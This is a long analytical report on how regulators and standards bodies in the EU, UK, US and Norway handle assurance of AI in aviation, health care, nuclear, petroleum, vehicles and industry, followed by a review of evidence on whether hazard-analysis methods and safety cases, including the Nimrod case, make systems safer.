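The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers nearly every sector. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates emergency calls, safety components in the supply of gas and electricity, and safety components of products, such as lifts, that need an outside assessment before sale. The emergency-call AI would be high-risk in an EU country, and the gas camera probably would be too if the turbine supplied the public grid.

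The duties cover all the subjects that a sociotechnical safety case has to bring together:

- Model behaviour: the system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life.
- Bias: the provider must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, and take measures against them.
- People: the design must let people oversee the system effectively and stay aware of automation bias.
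- Organisation: the provider needs a risk management system, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring after sale. The user must give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

The last duty usefully covers authority as well as competence. The word "appropriate" is less helpful, because nothing in the Act specifies, for example, whether a gas camera that misses one leak in 100 is acceptable.

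These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as emergency calls, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that should explain how to comply were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

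The high-risk duties do not directly bind makers of aircraft, cars, trains and ships, but the EU has to take those duties into account when it writes new safety rules for these sectors. Aviation has made the most progress on this.

### Aviation in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, it contains detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness", written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public could comment until March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its replies in September. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The second proposal, which had not appeared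 by September, will connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The EASA terms of reference list rules on pilots, air traffic controllers and aerodromes, among others. NPA 2025-07 is not binding until EASA completes both steps.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, for example by pointing out another aircraft on a display. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, people intervene little or not at all. The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a separate concept paper that extends the technical guidance to Level 3, including operations with no person present.

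In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four themes and advises authorities to consider them together rather than as separate checklists.

AI assurance covers the model and its data. The developer has to declare an operating domain, show that the data represent it, test the model's robustness and link the results to the safety assessment of the aircraft or service. Transparency covers what users and authorities need to know about the system's limits.

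On human factors, EASA holds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" This is a better question than whether a human role exists, because a person supervising a system may still fail to prevent an accident, as the drivers did who crashed on the test track while watching the road. But an applicant could answer it with an opinion, so an authority should also ask for results from staged failures.

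The ethics-based assessment covers fairness, privacy and the effect on people's work. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, ties the assessment's objectives to articles of the AI Act. The objectives include avoiding unfair bias and assessing the risk of deskilling, while over-reliance on the AI has moved to the human factors part. This division is a little awkward because bias and deskilling can also be safety problems, as when a warning system recognises some accents poorly or a pilot loses the skill to land without the AI. An applicant could complete the ethics assessment without changing the hazard analysis, unless the authority checks that the two agree.

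Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that, at first, it will limit how critical an AI system's function may be and will not permit a safety-related system to keep learning in service. Developers must retrain the model offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. This preserves the old assumption that an item stays fixed after approval. The more permissive AI Act allows a high-risk system to keep learning if the provider specified the changes beforehand and included them in the original assessment, much as in an American predetermined change control plan.

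EASA's ban places little burden on developers today, because most freeze their models anyway. It rules out the case that is hardest to assure, but it does not specify how much evidence each new frozen version needs.

The amount of evidence required depends on how much people rely on the AI, and EASA's paper applies this to software tools as well. An AI that an engineer uses to sort maintenance records may not need its own approval if somebody independently verifies all of its output, but it should be approved if others rely on that output unchecked. This rule is sensible as long as the verification catches errors, which an authority could check by asking for the results of tests with planted errors.

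*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives developers limited technical guidance on turning assumptions about the operation into requirements for the model and its data. For example, a developer may assume that an aircraft will use a landing camera only in daylight. Somebody must then decide whether a foggy dusk counts as daylight, which images represent daylight, and how to trace the decision from the operating manual to the training set. If one of these decisions were wrong, every later test would still look good.

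### The delayed aviation standard, and the American position

The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a standard that could supply some of that detail. It is known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its target date has slipped, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The European group was due to meet on 7 December with the standard still in draft, which leaves little time to finish it.

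The accompanying documents are also unfinished. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027, so even if the committee meets its target date for the standard, the first users will have the requirements before the examples. Advice on human factors has the same target date as the standard but will be in a separate report, which repeats the old division between the technical file and the human factors file.

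The draft covers only frozen models and less critical software, which fits EASA's cautious start. Given that restriction, EUROCAE's description of AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic" is odd, since frozen networks usually produce repeatable outputs.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has moved more gradually. Its July 2024 roadmap sets out principles instead of detailed requirements. The FAA wants to work within the existing system of aviation rules, start with uses where a failure would matter less, and rely on standards that industry agrees on. It also expects to treat AI that has finished learning differently from AI that is still learning. Until it has a recognised standard for learned components, the FAA has to agree with each applicant on much of the evidence needed. The delay to ARP6983 may therefore matter more in the United States than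 in Europe, where EASA is writing its own specifications.

### Health care in the United Kingdom

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, published its final report on 10 September 2026. Its remit went beyond devices to accountability, organisational governance and assurance of the whole health system (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 of its recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

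The Commission starts from the problem that current rules suit products that stay much the same and that somebody can assess once. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises what it would change:

- Model behaviour: manufacturers would report more regularly on how their devices perform. A new device could get a limited authorisation first, for use in hospitals that have shown they are ready for it, and full authorisation once it has evidence from practice. The MHRA would be able to approve planned changes in advance.
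- Bias: regulators would treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance.
- People: the MHRA would advise manufacturers on human factors in design, development and testing.
- Organisation: contracts would state which risk controls the manufacturer provides and which the hospital provides. Hospitals would get a set of tools for judging whether they are ready for a given product.

The recommendation on contracts would help with the staffing cut in the emergency-call example. If the contract stated that the AI depends on call handlers asking the standard questions in full, the control-room manager would have a reason to consult the developer before cutting the shift. The Commission does not want frontline staff to be "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after deployment. Staff cannot share that responsibility with the AI either. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*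 reports that a legal taskforce chaired by one of England's most senior judges has confirmed that AI has no legal personality under the law of England and Wales.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, welcomed the shared responsibility and especially the guidance on human factors (Taylor, 2026, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*). It has also begun to investigate ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. HTN reports that under the current framework, the MHRA does not regulate some of these products as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can still injure a patient. Patients depend on the clinician's review to catch such omissions,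 but nobody has to show how many clinicians catch.

Another gap is that manufacturers place many products that do count as devices in the lowest risk class on their own declaration. The Commission thinks some of these products need outside review before use.

Accepting a recommendation does not make it law, and British manufacturers still work under regulations from 2002, with stricter duties to monitor their devices since June 2025. The next practical step is a new phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's scheme for testing regulatory methods on real products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says that applications are open and that this phase will concentrate on surveillance after sale.

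### Nuclear power and petroleum

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals rather than detailed rules, and the operator of a nuclear site must show in a safety case how it meets them. For computer-based safety systems, ONR expects evidence that the developers built the system well, and evidence from examination and testing of the finished product by people independent of the developers.

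None of this excludes a learned component, and the safety case already has to cover operators and management, but the evidence is hard to produce. If almost every change to a model requires complete revalidation, as Adelard's study for ONR suggests, each new version would need both kinds of evidence again. The study informs the regulator but creates no duties. A paper that ONR published in September 2024 with its American and Canadian counterparts discusses human and organisational factors alongside the model, but it creates no duties either.

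The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) regulates safety in the country's petroleum industry. In a May 2025 letter, it said that its rules are technology-neutral and already suffice for AI. Its HTO (human, technology and organisation) approach requires companies to consider their operators and their own organisation together with the software. This is closer in principle to sociotechnical assurance than anything in the AI Act. Equinor classifies AI either as a safety barrier or as an influence on the people and equipment that form one, which shows that a company can fit AI into such rules. Companies can also use DNV's recommended practice, which is voluntary.

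However, a technology-neutral rule can still rely on a standard that is not. Havtil's guidelines recommend IEC 61508 for safety functions, and Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI in them. A company that wanted the gas camera to close the valves could use another method, but it would have to build its own argument to persuade Havtil that the result was as safe, instead of relying on the standard.

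### Road vehicles

Carmakers use three documents that divide the hazards by cause.

| Document | Hazards it covers | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | A memory fault changes a weight in the network |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limitations of a system that works as designed, and foreseeable misuse | The detector misses children, or the driver stops watching the road |
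| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Both kinds of error where they arise in an AI component | The training images contain too few children |

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two older standards to learned components. It describes how to derive requirements for the model, manage the data, test the trained model, monitor it in operation and argue that it is safe. An engineer who knows AMLAS would recognise most of this. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard.

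ISO 21448 matters most for accidents in which no part breaks. In Uber's crash in Tempe, for example, it would cover both the software's inability to predict a jaywalker's path and the driver's use of her phone. ISO 26262 sets requirements for safety culture and the independence of reviewers. None of the three standards limits how many more children than adults a detector may miss.

These documents are voluntary. Binding EU rules from 2022 require the maker of a fully automated vehicle to have a safety management system, which the authorities audit, and to report on safety once the vehicle is in use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal agency NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Cruise's incomplete reports were so serious partly because American regulators have few other sources of information.

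### Industrial equipment

In July 2026 a committee was still preparing the third edition of IEC 61508. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly in a table of software techniques, which recommends against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That entry dates from when AI usually meant written rules, and it offers no guidance on a learned model that recognises gas.

The more detailed work is happening outside IEC 61508. Committees have been drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440 to follow up the guidance in ISO/IEC TR 5469. The first of its three parts contains requirements, and the other two contain guidance and examples. Once complete, the specification could give assessors requirements to check a learned component against, which IEC 61508 does not currently provide.

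The standards still give human factors little coverage. The 2010 edition requires the hazard analysis to include all relevant human factor issues, but it devotes one sentence to this requirement and many pages to tables of software techniques. TR 5469 gives methods for protective devices but none for the people who supervise them. Vatn and Myklebust found few international standards on human factors in AI safety. Referring to the American scale of human readiness levels in a future edition would fill part of this gap.

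The omission again leaves operators to be covered in a separate document. A committee could defend this because its members are mostly equipment specialists and other standards cover control rooms and displays. But an engineer could then show that the gas camera meets its miss rate under TS 22440 and that the control room meets a standard for screen layout, without anyone testing whether operators notice a leak when the camera raises no alarm.

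### The requirements side by side

| Area | Model behaviour | Bias | People and organisation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most sectors | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Examine and correct the data | Oversight by competent people with authority; quality management | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU aviation | Evidence for a declared operating domain; no learning in service | Part of the ethics-based assessment | A realistic human role; monitoring in service | First proposal awaiting EASA's replies in September; ED-324 in draft |
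| US aviation | Existing rules, agreed case by case | No separate requirement | Existing rules on crews and operators | Binding general rules; AI roadmap is guidance |
| UK health care | Staged authorisation and regular reporting | Equity as part of safety | Human factors guidance; duties shared by contract | Government has accepted the recommendations; older device rules still apply |
| UK nuclear | Good development plus independent checks | Only the general duty to control risk | Part of the site's safety case | Binding general duties; AI papers are advisory |
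| Norwegian petroleum | Same duties as for other technology | Only the general duty to control risk | HTO approach | Binding general rules |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Requirements for the data, but no limits by group | Foreseeable misuse; safety culture | Voluntary standards; EU approval rules are binding |
| Other industry | TR 5469, with requirements to come in TS 22440 | Little | One general requirement on human factors; staff competence | 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still current in July |

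The sectors agree most on model behaviour, where nearly all expect developers to define an operating domain and test against it. They differ most on bias, which only the AI Act, EASA and the UK Commission address by name. None of the three sets a numerical limit comparable to the 1.5-point limit in the FDA's draft for oximeters.

### Adapt the old rules or write new ones?

The main disagreement is over whether AI needs its own rules. Havtil's position is to apply each sector's existing rules to AI and amend them where necessary, whereas the AI Act sets rules specifically for AI.

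Sector regulators know the hazards and have already decided how much risk to accept. An aviation authority can specify the consequences of failing to detect an aircraft at 10,000 metres, while a general AI law can only require what is "appropriate". Existing sector rules also cover the whole system. If only the presence of AI triggered extra scrutiny, MCAS and the pulse oximeter would not have received it, although both caused the kinds of harm that AI rules aim to prevent. Two sets of rules can also lead to two assessments of the same product, each with its own reviewer, and nobody responsible for the connection between them.

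The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, made a related argument to Halldale. It said that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that a "black box" is unsuitable for safety-critical functions. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks, since nobody can trace a requirement to their weights. AI may change pilots' jobs, so the association has an interest in the matter, but it makes a fair point that regulators should not accept a poorer understanding of a system because it is labelled "AI".

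The case for AI-specific rules is that general duties can go unapplied to a particular problem for years. In March 2025 the British government considered requiring manufacturers to provide evidence on AI bias and poor generalisation. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that the government said the essential requirements in the 2002 regulations would cover these risks. That may be legally correct, but makers of pulse oximeters also had a general duty to make safe devices, and the international standard still had no requirement on skin tone. Nearly nineteen months later, the government accepted recommendations that put equity at the centre of device regulation.

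HTN reports that 73% of those who responded to the Commission's research also disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance. The figure may overstate the discontent, since satisfied people have less reason to respond. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told a parliamentary inquiry that change is needed because the agency's methods are based on the assumption that a product takes many years to develop, and AI develops much faster.

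Suppliers also have an interest in common rules. A company that sells one vision model to railways, refineries and hospitals would rather describe its training data once than in three formats. Small regulators may also lack the staff to work out on their own what counts as good evidence about a neural network.

EASA's two-step plan combines general and sector-specific requirements. The first proposal sets out what any learned component in aviation needs, and the second is meant to attach those requirements to the rules for pilots, controllers and aircraft, where the acceptable risk is already known. EASA does not claim that other authorities should copy the plan, but it looks better than either approach alone, because questions about data and retraining are much the same in every sector but the consequences of a missed detection differ. Its weakness is that until the second step is complete,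 companies will have only general specifications that nobody has fitted to their part of aviation, and by then the model they want approved may be several versions old.

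## Is there evidence that these approaches make systems safer?

Judging whether sociotechnical methods make systems safer requires evidence on whether engineers use them, whether engineers find more hazards with them, and whether fewer people are harmed. These are separate questions because a method can be popular without finding more hazards, and finding more hazards prevents injuries only if someone acts on them.

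### Do engineers use the methods?

Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects that a University of York programme on assuring autonomy had supported across nine sectors. The reviewers looked for where each team had studied people and their work, then judged where such a study would have helped. Only the Welsh ambulance project had used a method for studying the wider work system, and three others had used STPA.

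The count is rough. The reviewers worked at York, judged the projects after the fact and gave no scoring criteria. Some projects, such as a legal study of crewless ships, had no particular system to analyse. The result is more credible because it reflects poorly on York's own programme, but the reviewers are also developing a human-centred framework, and finding a gap in current practice helps them argue for it.

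The reviewers' view that other projects would have benefited is also untested. One team, working on robots that help fruit pickers, had listed hazards with severity scores. The reviewers could not tell whether the team had considered the whole farm. They suggested STPA but did not do an analysis to see what the team had missed.

### Do analysts find more hazards?

Tests by other researchers are less one-sided than the comparisons that Leveson and Thomas cite in favour of STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The students did not know the researchers' hypotheses. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in each group's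 reports.

| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the shares were statistically significant, but each average comes from only three group reports. The shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers divided each count by the combined length of the three lists. If so, the figures compare the lengths of the lists and don't measure how many of the real requirements the students found. STPA also took the longest, and its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36% to about 10% when measured per minute.

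Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found almost the same number of hazards with each method. They studied a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher found 22 hazards with STPA, and another, who had not seen those results, found 21 with FMEA. The paper counts 13 hazards on both lists, nine only on the STPA list and eight only on the FMEA list. By that count, an engineer who used only one method would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards. The paper's matching table shows 11 STPA hazards without a counterpart, not nine, because two broad STPA hazards each matched two FMEA hazards.

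STPA gave more detailed causes, but only one analyst used each method, so the difference may be due to the analyst rather than the method. Neither analyst listed a hazard due to human error, which Sulaman and colleagues attribute to the system's limited human input. Yet drivers could learn to ignore the warning and wait for the system to brake, which seems an obvious hazard to consider. STPA can cover such behaviour, but only if the analyst thinks to include it.

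In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tested four methods in three workshops, each with eight or nine industry practitioners. They concluded that no method was effective alone across all the cases. They always tested STPA last, more than six hours into the day, when the participants were probably tired but also knew the case well.

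*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports on introducing STPA to 59 staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear regulator. The staff found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is closer to practice than an exercise with students, but Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. A fairer comparison would also have had a fresh team use FMEA on designs that STPA teams had already studied. The NRC staff also noted that they had no specific criteria for judging the quality of someone else's STPA, which is a serious gap for a regulator.

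The number of analysts may matter as much as the method. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with another systems-based method, but that their pooled analyses were much better. A company that replaces one FMEA analyst with a team using STPA could easily credit STPA for what the extra people found.

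Researchers could run a better experiment at an affordable cost by planting 20 hazards in a realistic design and giving teams of equal size the same time to find them. Suppose teams found six on average with one method and nine with the other, with a standard deviation of three. About 16 teams per method would then give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The planted hazards should come from real accidents, because people who invent hazards may favour the kind that their preferred method finds.

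### Do fewer people come to harm?

Aviation has had no accidents from failed verification, which is some evidence that assurance makes systems safer. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers achieved this mainly through code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. But airlines also have trained pilots, regular maintenance and accident investigators, and no similar fleet has flown without the assurance for comparison. The record also provides little evidence about written safety cases, since DO-178C leaves most of its argument unstated. The accidents that did happen point to weaknesses in requirements, hazard analysis and organisations. Sociotechnical methods are meant to improve these areas, so the record supports the need for them but doesn't show that they work.

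Three AI projects, the Welsh ambulance project, the nuclear glovebox and the Dutch air traffic prototype, had not put an AI into service, so they could not have shown an effect on harm. Single safeguards are easier to test. For example, a randomised trial tested the traffic-light display that improved doctors' diagnoses, though with written cases instead of patients.

A whole assurance programme is much harder to test because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a plant's turbine hall has an explosion once in 1,000 years on average and sociotechnical assurance would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 plant-years with the programme and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 plants in each group, the study would take 94 years, and the plants would replace their AI many times in that time. Comparing companies that chose the programme with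 companies that did not would be misleading, because the first group might have been more careful to begin with or have more dangerous plants.

Researchers can study more frequent events instead. If operators at each plant fail to handle one leak a year and the programme halves that, 47 plant-years in each group are enough to detect the difference. However, a programme that encourages people to report problems can raise the recorded number of unhandled leaks while the true number falls. Researchers can avoid this problem by staging leaks. Similarly, the NRC tested methods of predicting human error by comparing their predictions with how real crews performed in simulated accidents. Researchers would still have to show that plants with fewer unhandled leaks have fewer explosions.

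### The Nimrod Review

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

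Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case "riddled with errors". He wrote that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the task became a "tick-box" exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the passage. The flying record was also weak statistical evidence of safety, because by the 3/n rule, 30 years without a fire like XV230's would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above one in ten years.

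The strongest criticism of safety cases is that they can make a system less safe. People who have to argue that an aircraft is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a long safety case can then reassure managers who have not read it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the Nimrod safety case diverted resources from managing safety, which, if true, means the aircraft might have been safer without it.

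Haddon-Cave thought that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That is plausible, though risks look more obvious in hindsight. His view also makes the method hard to criticise, because its supporters can dismiss any safety case that fails as a bad one. However, a review of one accident cannot show how often writing a safety case led engineers to correct a fault. In a later speech, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that many of his 84 recommendations aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify the process.

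*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of a similar danger of "paper safety" in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Proposals for these cases focus on showing that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because they do not crash in tests.

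### Counter-arguments and independent review

Bloomfield and Rushby advocate a stricter form of safety case, which they call Assurance 2.0. The writers of the case look for reasons why a claim might be false, record them, and change the design or the argument until no credible doubt could overturn the conclusion. They also have to deal explicitly with bias in their own judgement. On the Nimrod, they might have asked where leaking fuel could meet a hot surface, which they could not have answered by pointing to 30 years of successful flying.

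Assurance 2.0 addresses the right weakness, but its developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, argue for it mainly from experience. People who are convinced that a system is safe can also list weak objections and answer them all. A bolder option is for a separate team to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. That is not a strong reason against writing both kinds of case, at least for the most dangerous systems.

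Independent review is another common reply to the criticism. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so appointing a reviewer from a separate company is not enough. Reviewers also need access to the system, time to study it and the power to withhold approval.

### A test of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tested a broader kind of outside review. Assessors interview people in every role, from senior managers to users, then rate both the development process and its results on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The researchers tried this on a tool for tagging business documents in a large private company, where they interviewed four people, and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or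 governance what they thought of the framework.

The main finding was that the timing of an assessment matters. The company had built the tagging tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI. The developers had not consulted users enough, and the company never deployed the tool. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment at the start would have made this failure less costly. Late assessments are also harder because knowledge of the project gets lost. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one of its users found it hard to answer questions about work done long ago. The researchers therefore suggest that organisations with limited resources be assessed early. For a turbine hall, one early assessment would not be enough, because nobody could yet test the finished model or the operators who would use it.

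Participants worried about the money and staff time the process would take. Kim and colleagues leave measuring these costs to future work. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Weak demand may also be a problem in Britain, where independent assurers make up a fairly small part of a market of more than 524 companies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

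The test supports only modest conclusions. Neither system was safety-critical, and the researchers applied their own framework, which they had refined on the first system. They collected no data on how well either AI performed, so they mainly tested the part of the framework that deals with process. The consultancy PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that proving effectiveness would take a randomised study over several years. Still, this is more evidence than exists for many other tools. In a survey they cite, about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had not even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

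### More paperwork or different decisions?

Wider assurance produces more documents, and writing them takes time from other safety work. Consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101. The risk that paperwork displaces safety work is probably greatest for human and organisational claims, because a company can support "our operators are trained" with an attendance list but has to run a test to find out how many leaks its camera misses.

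Slides by HyungJun Kim describe an American missile defence system that had already gone through standard hazard analysis. Two people then spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months to fix them. This account is second-hand and cannot show that the flaws would have hurt anyone, but the delay is a sign that the assessment was more than paperwork, because few organisations would accept such a delay for the sake of appearances.

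Companies could record what each assessment finding changed, such as a design, an alarm limit, a roster or a release date. Trivial changes could easily inflate the count, so an outside reviewer should look at the few most expensive ones. If the findings have led to no changes after several years, the system may be exceptionally safe, but before concluding that, the company should check whether its assessors can find faults planted to test them.

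The extra work seems worthwhile when it starts before the main decisions are made and includes tests of what people actually do. It is much harder to justify when it only adds documents about a finished system. For example, work on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case began after the aircraft had been flying for three decades, when the easiest conclusion was that nothing needed to change.
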